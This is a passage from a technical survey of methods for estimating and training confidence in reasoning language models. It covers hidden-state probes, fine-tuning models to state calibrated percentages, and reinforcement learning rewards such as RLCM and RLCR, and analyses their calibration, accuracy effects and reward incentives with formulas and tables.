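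A probe could achieve much of this performance by recognising hard problems. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so knowing only which group a problem belonged to would give an AUROC of about 0.77. David tested the two groups separately and still found an AUROC of 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each group, and he had only one chain per problem, so he couldn't check whether the probe distinguished a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

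Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran that check on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems by a different 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. AUROC compares pairs of correct and wrong attempts, so it separates into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{same problem}} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{different problems}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. With one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero. A similar probe after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 overall, close to David's result. On the 22 problems with enough of both outcomes, its AUROC within the same problem was 0.496, no better than chance, and it stayed near chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

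This is strong evidence that the early signal mostly reflects the difficulty of the problem. Bulut also trained a probe to detect differences between attempts at the same problem, and its AUROC reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of that signal came from three problems where the model rarely failed. Other studies fit this explanation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes that read hidden states before the model had written anything had an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings. Because no chain exists at that point, such probes estimate whether the model can solve the problem rather than whether a particular chain is going well.

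Sampling several attempts per problem doesn't solve the measurement problem unless one reports AUROC separately for pairs of attempts at the same question and pairs from different questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of pairs came from different questions. One score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.799 overall but only 0.583 within the same question.

Bulut's result doesn't settle what a probe can learn later in a chain, especially after the model has reached an answer. He predicts that Zhang and colleagues' results would shrink under the same test, but he didn't run it. Answerability also changes along a chain in a way that difficulty can't explain. In the example chain, the labels rise from 0 to 1 on a single problem. A predictor given only the problem would do best by outputting 0.5 at all four cuts, with an average loss of 0.693. The probe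 in the earlier table averages 0.348. Some of this gain could come from tracking how many tokens the model has written, so a fair baseline should include the token count as well as the problem.

There is some evidence that probes on finished solutions detect more than the difficulty of the problem. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared probes with a language model acting as a judge, using three models and five levels of difficulty on MATH. The probe had a higher AUROC in all 15 combinations of model and level, by 0.021 to 0.188. The levels are broad, so the comparison controls for difficulty only roughly.

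Much of the information that a probe uses may also be visible in the text. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that used 11 features of the written chain, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text classifier. The differences were statistically significant but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for a meaningful difference.

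Their probe was well calibrated overall, but it was worst at detecting some of the most serious failures. It gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers when the chain had passed a point after which continuations almost never succeeded. The figure was 47% when continuations from every tested prefix still had a reasonable chance of success. A second probe, trained on success rates from continuations, gave lower scores to the chains that could no longer recover than to the others. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this difference came from the labels.

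## Teaching the model to state its confidence

A probe reads hidden states, which most users of a commercial model can't access. A model that writes its confidence as text avoids this problem. To train one, a researcher takes a prefix and appends a fixed phrase, such as "Chance that I could answer correctly now:", followed by the label as a percentage. The loss covers only the percentage, because training on the rest would also teach the model to imitate the chain, including its mistakes.

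In the example chain, the labels 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 become "0%", "25%", "75%" and "100%". Next-token training treats these as unrelated categories. If the label is "75%", the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to "75%", so it is the same whether the rest of the probability went to "74%" or "3%".

### When the likeliest confidence is not the average

Suppose a model can't tell apart the prefixes in some group, and half of them have the label 0% and half 100%. If $w_i$ is the share of labels at level $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability of writing that level, the average cross-entropy is

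$$-\sum_i w_i \log q_i,$$

which is smallest when $q_i = w_i$ for every level. The model therefore learns to put half its probability on "0%" and half on "100%". The average over this distribution is 50%, which is correct, but a system that outputs the likeliest text will write one of the extremes. A probe trained on the same labels would output 0.5.

Sampling the confidence doesn't fix this. The table gives the expected Brier score for a group of prefixes with answerability $p$ when every label comes from a single forced answer.

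| Answerability | Write the likeliest level | Sample a level | Report the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

A low sampling temperature also distorts the average. At temperature 0.6, a model that has learned to write "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3 will write "100%" about 80% of the time.

Using several forced answers per prefix reduces the problem. With four answers and an answerability of 0.5, the most likely label is 50%. At 0.85, the most likely label is still 100%, because all four answers are correct 52% of the time. With 16 answers, the most likely label is always within 0.06 of the answerability. But more answers don't help when the model can't distinguish prefixes that have very different answerabilities.

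If a system can read the model's token probabilities, it can compute the average confidence from them. Otherwise, it can sample several confidences at temperature 1 and average them, or the researcher can change the loss.

### A loss that accounts for distance

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, changed the loss. Their method has the model answer a question and then takes its probabilities for the tokens that stand for confidence levels, rescaled to sum to 1. If level $i$ stands for the confidence $c_i$, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

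$$L = \sum_i q_i (y - c_i)^2.$$

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence. When the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$E[L] = p(1-p) + \sum_i q_i (c_i - p)^2.$$

Training can't change the first term. The second is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and $p$, so it is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the level nearest $p$. For the group with half its labels at each extreme, the two losses favour different outputs:

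| Model's output | Cross-entropy | ConfTuner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| "0%" and "100%" with probability 0.5 each | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Always "50%" | Infinite | 0.25 |

ConfTuner needs only one graded answer per question. Replacing $y$ with the share of correct forced answers would reduce the noise in training without changing the best output.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three ordinary instruction-following models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy usually changed little, though Llama's fell from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

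The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Qwen's ECE was still 0.421 on new questions from HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on. The gradient may be part of the reason. For the logit of level $i$, it is

$$q_i\left[(y-c_i)^2 - L\right],$$

which is close to zero for any level that the model almost never uses. Cross-entropy gives a strong signal in the same situation. If the label is "30%" and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the gradient for that level is −0.999.

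Training the language model itself also worked better than adding a classifier to its unmodified hidden states. For Llama, the better of two linear classifiers had an average ECE of 0.131 and an AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.108 and 0.674 for ConfTuner. Li and colleagues suggest that ConfTuner can teach the model to keep information about correctness in its final hidden state, whereas the classifier can only use the information already there.

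### ConfSFT: stating confidence during the chain

ConfTuner asks for a confidence after a short answer. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, trained reasoning models to predict a confidence partway through their thinking. Their method, ConfSFT, works like the truncation procedure but uses no answer key:

1. The model writes eight chains for each of about 87 problems from past AIME competitions.
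2. ConfSFT cuts each chain just before every "Wait". If there are more than 32 cuts, it keeps 32 that are spread roughly evenly along the chain.
3. At each cut, it adds a stem that ends in "The final answer is" and an open box, without closing the thinking. The model fills the box with its likeliest answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, up to 16 tokens.
4. The confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens:

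$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

5. ConfSFT rounds this score up to the next multiple of 2% and places it after a sentence ending "my confidence in the answer so far is".
6. It fine-tunes the model with the loss on the percentage only. The updated model then writes new chains for the next group of problems.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their geometric mean is 0.71, so the label is "72%". The chance that the model would give the same answer again is only 0.36, half the label's value.

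Hosseini and colleagues warn that the score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such answers are correct. In 480 chains on AIME 2024, higher scores went with more correct answers, but the score was more closely related to whether the answer matched the model's eventual one. The researchers tested how well the fine-tuned model predicts the score, which doesn't show whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

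The main result is that the fine-tuned model writes shorter chains of thought than the original model, even though the loss has no term for length. This happens when the model receives an ordinary prompt, without a request for its confidence, and no rule stops its thinking. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

| Model | Reduction in tokens | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
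|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 11.1% | +1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.3% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.1% | −0.6 |

For Qwen3-4B, the saving was slightly larger than the 17.2% from On-Policy SFT, which trains a model on its own short, correct solutions. Average accuracy held up, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell by 1.9 points for Qwen and 2.9 for GPT-OSS, and accuracy on GPQA fell by 1.8 points for Gemma. The 95% confidence intervals for these three drops exclude zero.

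To test whether the labels mattered, Hosseini and colleagues repeated the training with other targets and measured the change in token count on the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

| Training target | Gemma | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| ConfSFT's score | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| The same scores, shuffled between prefixes | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Share of the thinking completed at the cut | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| 100% if the trial answer is correct, otherwise 2% | +5.9% | −2.9% |

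Shuffling keeps the same mix of percentages but breaks their connection to the prefixes. With shuffled labels, the saving disappeared, so learning to write percentages doesn't shorten the chains on its own. The control based on position, however, gave more than half of the full saving on Gemma. The comparison also used the same problems the study had used to choose its checkpoints, and for Nemotron, the model trained on shuffled labels came from an earlier training round than the others. None of these tests explains why learning to predict the score makes a model think for less time.

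### Replacing the score with sampled correctness

If the label were the share of forced answers that are correct, ConfSFT would train the model to predict answerability. That label would differ most from ConfSFT's own when the model favours a wrong answer. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.75 to a one-token wrong answer and 0.25 to the right one, ConfSFT's label would be 76%, while the share of correct forced answers would average 25%.

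The change would require an answer key and several sampled answers at each cut. The researcher would have to replace both the labels and the chains after every round, as ConfSFT already does, because fine-tuning changes the model's answerability. The researcher would also need ConfTuner's loss, or some way to average the model's output distribution, to avoid the extremes that cross-entropy can produce.

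The stated confidence could then be calibrated, but the chains might not get shorter. The closest evidence is the control with targets of 100% and 2%, which lengthened Gemma's chains and shortened Nemotron's only slightly. Unlike ConfSFT's labels, the control's labels depend on correctness and have only two levels, so graded labels based on correctness might give a different result.

### Turning a probe's estimates into text

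Another option is to train a probe and then train the model to state the probe's estimates in text. Xi, Zhang and colleagues did this in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), using short factual questions and two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state between the thinking and the answer to predict whether the finished response was correct. The probe was much better calibrated than the models' own stated confidence. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the probe's ECE was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

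They then sampled 20 responses to each training question and replaced every confidence the model had written, both in the chain and after the answer, with the probe's estimate. In one response, Qwen wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and gave its confidence as 85. The probe's estimate was about 0.66, so they changed the confidence to 66 in both places. They used a second language model to filter out responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, such as those that called an answer "definitely true" and then gave it a confidence of 35. They then fine-tuned the pretrained base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

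The table compares the resulting Qwen models with the original. The last two columns average three datasets that played no part in training.

| Source of the confidence targets | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no new targets | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share of sampled responses that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
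| Probe, separate estimate for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe, average estimate for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Fine-tuning without replacing the numbers left ECE on the other datasets at 0.522, so nearly all the improvement came from the new targets. Ministral's ECE on the other datasets also fell, from 0.634 to 0.089, when the targets were question averages.

The second row is the most relevant to the truncation procedure because both take their targets from sampled correctness. These targets measured accuracy on each training question more precisely than the probe did, yet they produced a worse-calibrated model. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the two kinds of target. When they kept the order of the sampled success rates but used the probe's less extreme values, ECE on the other datasets stayed at 0.233. When they kept the probe's order but used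 the success rates' values, ECE fell to 0.145.

They suggest that a model can learn the probe's ordering because the probe reads the model's own hidden states. Success rates also vary in ways the hidden states don't reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation, which doesn't help on new questions. Next-token training could make this worse, because a model that can't distinguish questions with labels near 0% from those with labels near 100% learns to write one extreme or the other. A probe has already averaged over such questions, so similar hidden states get similar targets.

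ConfTuner's result fits this explanation. It also learns from correctness, but its loss favours the average, and its ECE on the other datasets was 0.125 instead of 0.227. The comparison is imperfect because ConfTuner started from a different version of Qwen and Xi and colleagues ran it only once. The results suggest two approaches to test with labels from forced answers: using ConfTuner's loss, or training a probe on the labels and using its estimates as the text targets.

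Although ConfTuner had the best AUROC on the other datasets, its final confidence sometimes contradicted one stated earlier in the chain of thought. About 22% of responses stated a confidence during the thinking as well as at the end. In 28.0% of these, ConfTuner's two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for the model trained on the probe's estimates for each response. About 6% of all ConfTuner's responses therefore contained a contradiction this large. ConfTuner trains only the final number, so its loss doesn't keep the two consistent. Xi and colleagues edited both numbers in their training data.

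The method also passes on the probe's weaknesses. Among responses to the same question, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of only 0.650, so it mostly detected which questions the model could answer. This explains why averaging its estimates over each question lost nothing. Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned model reliably detected repeated mistakes. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every method. On MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated, so prefixes from mathematics problems would need a probe trained on mathematics.

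### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can further improve stated confidence by rewarding numbers that match the outcome, but it learns only from the numbers the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, call the distribution of these numbers before reinforcement learning the "confidence prior". They sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high confidence.

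Suppose a model writes "95%" with probability 0.99 and "30%" with probability 0.01, on a question where its answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the reward is the negative squared error of the confidence, the gradient that raises the logit for "30%" is

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times (0.95 - 0.30)^2 \approx 0.004.$$

If the model used the two levels equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times larger. The model also has to write "30%" before it can receive any reward for it, and there is a 92% chance that it never does in a group of eight attempts. The gradient of ConfTuner's loss also vanishes for levels the model rarely uses, but reinforcement learning adds sampling noise.

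This affected RLCR, a training method that rewards correct answers and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward. After training with RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a set of quantitative science problems, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

CalibSFT, the method that Wang, Luo and colleagues propose, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. If $g$ is the share of correct answers and $y$ is 1 or 0 for one particular answer, the target for that answer is

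$$c^* = 0.5g + 0.5y.$$

When 40 of the 50 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a target of 0.90 and each wrong one 0.40. The average target is 0.80, matching the success rate. The mixture is a compromise, because an answer that is certain to be wrong should have a confidence of 0, not 0.40. Finlay and colleagues used the same mixture as a reward target in one of the methods they compared with CALIBER.

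The answers to many questions were all correct or all wrong, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Training on all these targets would replace a cluster at high confidence with clusters at 0 and 1. CalibSFT therefore selects 349 responses for each of the 100 possible targets. It trains the model to write the confidence in every response, but to reproduce the reasoning and answer only when the answer is correct.

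Under this formula, correct answers always get targets above 0.5 and wrong answers always get targets below it, so balancing the targets means that exactly half the selected answers are wrong. This probably explains why the model was badly underconfident on easy questions straight after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, where it solved about 95% of the problems, its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Reinforcement learning with RLCR then corrected this, lowering ECE on GSM8K to 0.028, compared with 0.056 for RLCR without the fine-tuning.

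Wang, Luo and colleagues tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones. Each cell gives the average without CalibSFT, then with it.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
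| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Every average improved, and average accuracy rose by one to two percentage points. ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. The models with CalibSFT also had an extra stage of training, which included correct solutions to imitate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a wider range of confidences. However, measurements during training support the proposed explanation. CalibSFT roughly doubled the number of different confidences a model wrote across its eight attempts at a question.

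Unlike the other four methods, ReDoubt trains accuracy and confidence separately. The model first learns to answer correctly through outcome-only reinforcement learning. ReDoubt then stops optimising the reasoning and trains only the confidence. The reward in this second stage is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used for probes, clipped to avoid infinite penalties. CalibSFT fits between the two stages.

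## Rewarding good confidence during reinforcement learning

RLCR and similar methods reward a confidence that the model writes once, at the end of its response. Wang and colleagues' RLCM (Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin) instead rewards a probe's confidence at several cuts along the chain, and the model never states a number. The model receives extra reward for chains in which the probe is more confident at cuts where forced answers are mostly correct than at cuts where they are mostly wrong.

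### RLCM's training loop

Each of the 600 training steps has seven parts:

1. The model writes six chains for each problem, at a temperature of 0.8 and with a limit of 8,000 tokens.
2. RLCM cuts every chain $y$ at preset token counts and computes a label $Y_b$ at each cut $b$ from four forced answers.
3. The probe outputs a confidence $C_b$ at each cut and trains on the labels.
4. RLCM sorts the cuts into two sets, $B^+$ where $Y_b \ge \frac{1}{2}$ and $B^-$ where $Y_b < \frac{1}{2}$.
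5. The margin reward is the difference in mean confidence between the two sets:

$$R_{\text{margin}}(y) = \frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b \in B^+} C_b - \frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b \in B^-} C_b.$$

6. RLCM adds this to the reward for the final answer, $R_{\text{ans}}$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{ans}}(y) + 0.1 \times R_{\text{margin}}(y).$$

7. GRPO standardises the total rewards of the six chains in the usual way and updates the model. A chain's standardised reward is called its advantage.

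In the example chain, the labels are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Suppose the probe now outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, slightly lower at the last cut than in the earlier example. The margin is

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.8}{2} - \frac{0.1 + 0.2}{2} = 0.70 - 0.15 = 0.55.$$

If the final answer is correct, the total reward is 1.055.

Wang and colleagues call this process supervision because the reward depends on intermediate points. But GRPO gives every token in a chain the same advantage, so the reward doesn't identify which part of the chain widened the margin. The model can only learn this from comparisons across many chains.

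### What the margin reward favours

If the true answerabilities in the example equal the labels, a perfectly calibrated probe outputs 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the margin is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. A probe that exaggerates and outputs 0, 0, 1 and 1 has a margin of 1, so it gets a higher reward.

This follows from the shape of the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study rewards that use one function of the confidence, $f(c)$, when the model is correct and another, $g(c)$, when it is wrong. If the chance of being correct is $p$, the expected reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. For calibration, this must be highest at $c = p$, which requires

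$$p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0.$$

The Brier reward, with $f(c) = -(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, meets this condition at every $p$. The margin reward is linear, rising with confidence on one side of the split and falling on the other, like $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = -c$. The expected reward is then $(2p-1)c$, so the best confidence is 1 when $p$ is above one half and 0 when it is below. By contrast, *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni et al.) uses a reward whose optimal policy is perfectly calibrated.

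In RLCM, calibration has to come from the probe's own loss, because the margin reward doesn't update the probe's weights. The reward updates only the model's weights, which changes the chains the model tends to write and the hidden states the probe reads. Suppose the model starts writing "this must be right" after it reaches a candidate answer, and the phrase raises the probe's output from 0.75 to 0.95. The margin grows, so GRPO reinforces the phrase. But in later batches, the probe also trains on prefixes that contain the phrase. If their labels still average 0.75, the probe's loss pulls the output back to 0.75.

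With a probe that keeps up in this way, the model can widen the margin by making good and bad prefixes easier to tell apart. If the probe can't distinguish prefixes with an answerability of 0.25 from equally common ones at 0.75, it outputs 0.5 for both and the margin is zero. If the hidden states come to reflect the difference, the margin rises to 0.5. The model can also widen the margin by changing the answerabilities themselves, which isn't always an improvement. If answerability at the second cut of the example chain fell from 0.25 to 0, the margin under a calibrated probe would rise from 0.75 to 0.875, even though the model would be less able to answer at that point.

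### When every prefix falls on one side

On an easy question, all the forced answers may be correct from the first cut. $B^-$ is then empty and RLCM counts its term as zero, so the reward is the mean confidence, which is highest when the probe is certain at every cut. On a question the model can't solve, $B^+$ is empty and the reward is minus the mean confidence. Its maximum is zero, which it reaches only if the probe outputs 0 at every cut.

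The margin depends on the size of the gaps between the confidences, although the paper describes it as depending only on their relative order. Outputs of 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52 have the same order as those in the example but a margin of only 0.03. Adding a constant to every output leaves the margin unchanged if both sets contain cuts, but not if one is empty.

The switch between these cases is abrupt. Suppose the labels are 0.25, 1, 1 and 1, and the outputs are 0.45, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The margin is 0.45. If one more forced answer at the first cut happened to be correct, that cut's label would be 0.5, all four cuts would be in $B^+$, and the reward would jump to 0.79. Because each cut has only four forced answers, such chance changes are common for labels near one half.

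### Where the weight matters

The margin has a weight of only 0.1 in the reward, but its influence also depends on whether the six chains differ in correctness, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of their total rewards. Suppose the margins are 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. If three chains are correct and three are wrong, the standard deviation is about 1. A correct chain then gets an advantage of 1.01 with the widest margin and 0.99 with the narrowest, so the margin has little effect.

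If all six chains are correct, their rewards differ only in the margin. The chain with the widest margin gets an advantage of +1.55, and the one with the narrowest gets −1.55. The margin's weight scales both the reward differences and the standard deviation, so it cancels out, and a weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages. Outcome-only GRPO learns nothing from such a group. On a problem the model solves 90% of the time, all six chains are correct in 53% of groups. Groups in which all six chains are wrong work the same way. In those groups, GRPO mostly reinforces the chains in which the probe was least confident, which may reduce overconfidence.

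This may partly explain why the weight made so little difference. Wang and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on their 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, accuracy stayed between 48.2% and 50.0% and ECE between 0.061 and 0.077, with no trade-off between the two as the weight grew. Their main setting, 0.1, had the lowest ECE. But cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because the weight of a Brier reward cancels in the same groups, and changing that weight did affect accuracy and calibration in their experiments.

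The sweep doesn't include a run where the margin reward has zero weight but the probe still trains alongside the model. Such a run would separate the effect of the margin reward from the effect of the probe's larger training set. The comparison with ordinary GRPO, which had an ECE of 0.108 on the same benchmark, combines both effects.

RLCM also affected the wording of the chains, which its reward doesn't directly score. On AIME 2025, ordinary GRPO made self-correction phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" much rarer, while RLCM kept them about as common as in the original model. This could matter for calibration, since Yoon and colleagues found that removing detours and reconsiderations made stated confidence worse. The counts alone don't show that the phrases caused RLCM's better calibration.

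### Final answers against every cut, Brier against margin

To find out which part of the reward matters, Wang and colleagues trained four versions with the same kind of probe and the same weight. Two reward the probe's confidence only at the end of the chain, and two reward it at every cut. In each pair, one version subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the label, and the other uses a margin. OlympiadBench, the first benchmark in the table, contains olympiad-level problems.

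| Where and how confidence is rewarded | OlympiadBench accuracy | ECE | AIME 2024 accuracy | ECE | AIME 2025 accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End only, Brier | 56.4% | 0.200 | 49.6% | 0.224 | 36.6% | 0.317 |
| End only, margin | 52.6% | 0.126 | 45.6% | 0.122 | 32.8% | 0.201 |
| Every cut, Brier | 54.9% | 0.100 | 49.3% | 0.064 | 35.0% | 0.171 |
| Every cut, margin (RLCM) | 56.0% | 0.068 | 49.2% | 0.061 | 36.0% | 0.123 |

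Rewarding confidence at every cut lowered ECE more than changing the reward from Brier to margin. With the Brier reward, rewarding every cut lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.16. Changing to the margin reward at every cut lowered it by a further 0.032 on OlympiadBench, 0.048 on AIME 2025 and only 0.003 on AIME 2024. The margin reward had a clearer effect on overconfidence than on ECE overall. On OlympiadBench, the part of the error from overconfident bins fell from 0.100 to 0.002.

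The two versions that reward only the end of the chain are weak comparisons. The end-only margin adds $0.1 \times C$ to the reward when the answer is correct and nothing when it is wrong. A true counterpart of RLCM would also subtract the confidence of wrong answers. Without that term, the reward never penalizes confidence, so we can't use this version to learn what a margin at the end of the chain would achieve.

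The end-only Brier version had a higher ECE than ordinary GRPO on all three benchmarks, and nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. This is odd, because its reward is a proper scoring rule. If this version also trained its probe only on completed chains, the probe would have had one prefix per chain to learn from instead of several, and that could have caused the poor calibration rather than the reward.

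### Does matching scores cost accuracy?

Wang and colleagues chose a margin because they believe that matching confidence to correctness directly interferes with learning to answer correctly. A Brier penalty sets a separate target for every answer. They describe these targets as noisy and only weakly aligned with the direction accuracy training moves the model. As evidence, they varied the penalty's weight and found that better calibration tended to come with lower accuracy.

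The conflict isn't in the reward itself. Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus $\lambda$ times the squared error of the confidence. If the model reports its true chance of being right, $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \lambda p(1-p).$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to $p$ is $1 - \lambda + 2\lambda p$, which is never negative when $\lambda$ is 1 or less. A more accurate model therefore receives at least as much expected reward as a less accurate one. A correct answer also never scores below a wrong one, since it gets at least $1-\lambda$ and a wrong answer gets at most 0. Any loss of accuracy must come from the training process, for example noise in the updates.

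The four-way comparison shows little sign of such a loss. The end-only Brier version had the highest accuracy of the four on all three benchmarks. It was within one percentage point of ordinary GRPO on OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, and 1.7 points above it on AIME 2024. With the Brier reward at every cut, accuracy was about one point lower than RLCM's on two benchmarks and almost equal on the third. These gaps are too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 problems in each AIME competition, so sampling alone gives each AIME accuracy a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Only a margin reward clearly lowered accuracy, by about four points.

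Other results are mixed but point to a small loss of accuracy at most. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025), which introduced RLCR, reports that its Brier-style reward improves both accuracy and calibration. However, a method can improve on its starting model and still be less accurate than GRPO. In Wang and colleagues' runs, RLCR's average accuracy in mathematics was 1.1 points below GRPO's. Finlay and colleagues also saw small losses in accuracy with CALIBER.

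Noise is also an unconvincing reason to prefer the margin. At every cut, the margin uses the same four forced answers as the Brier reward, but it discards information by keeping only whether their share is above or below one half. The margin may still be easier to learn from because it leaves the exact confidence to the probe's loss, but the experiments don't separate this explanation from others.

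### Progressive confidence shaping

*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2026) uses truncated chains to improve the reasoning itself. It addresses premature confidence, in which the model settles on an answer at the start of the chain and spends the rest justifying it.

To measure premature confidence, they cut each chain at every tenth of its length, from 0% to 100%, sample forced answers at each cut, and record the share that match the model's own final answer. They compute the Spearman rank correlation between this share and the position of the cut. A share that rises steadily gives a correlation near 1. They call a chain prematurely confident if the correlation is below 0.4.

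Another language model, o3-mini, checked the chains of thought of two 32-billion-parameter models on four sets of questions for contradictions, unsupported conclusions and similar flaws. On commonsense questions, prematurely confident chains had 0.47 flaws on average, compared with 0.17 for the others. On law school admission questions, the averages were 5.84 and 4.36 flaws. The difference was much smaller on graduate-level science (2.78 against 2.50) and on long puzzles such as murder mysteries (1.14 against 1.05), and for the puzzles it reversed at some other thresholds. Wrong answers don't fully explain the difference, because even among correct answers to the commonsense questions, 10.0% of prematurely confident chains contained a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others.

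Training uses a different measure of confidence. Progressive confidence shaping cuts each chain at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% and measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer at each cut, so its "confidence" is answerability. It uses neither a probe nor the model's stated confidence. On the arithmetic task, it samples ten forced answers per cut and records the share that match the answer key. On science and mathematics questions, it uses the probability of the correct answer in the model's output.

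The method multiplies the six shares $c$ by fixed weights $w$ and subtracts the result from the GRPO advantage $A$:

$$\tilde{A} = A - \eta \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5).$$

High answerability lowers the advantage if it comes early in the chain and raises it if it comes late. The coefficient $\eta$ scales this bonus. The table compares the unscaled bonus with RLCM's margin for the same six shares, assuming a probe whose outputs equal those shares. The row for the example chain interpolates between its four labels.

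| Share of correct forced answers | Shaping bonus | RLCM's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Example chain: 0, 0, 0.15, 0.45, 0.80, 1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Steady rise: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Sudden jump: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Correct throughout: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong throughout: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, then wrong: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.90 | 1 |

Gai and colleagues say their method rewards gradual growth, but it gives a higher reward for a sudden jump halfway through than for a steady rise. RLCM's margin doesn't depend on the order of the cuts, so a chain that goes from the right answer to a wrong one still gets the full margin, and only the reward for the final answer counts against it.

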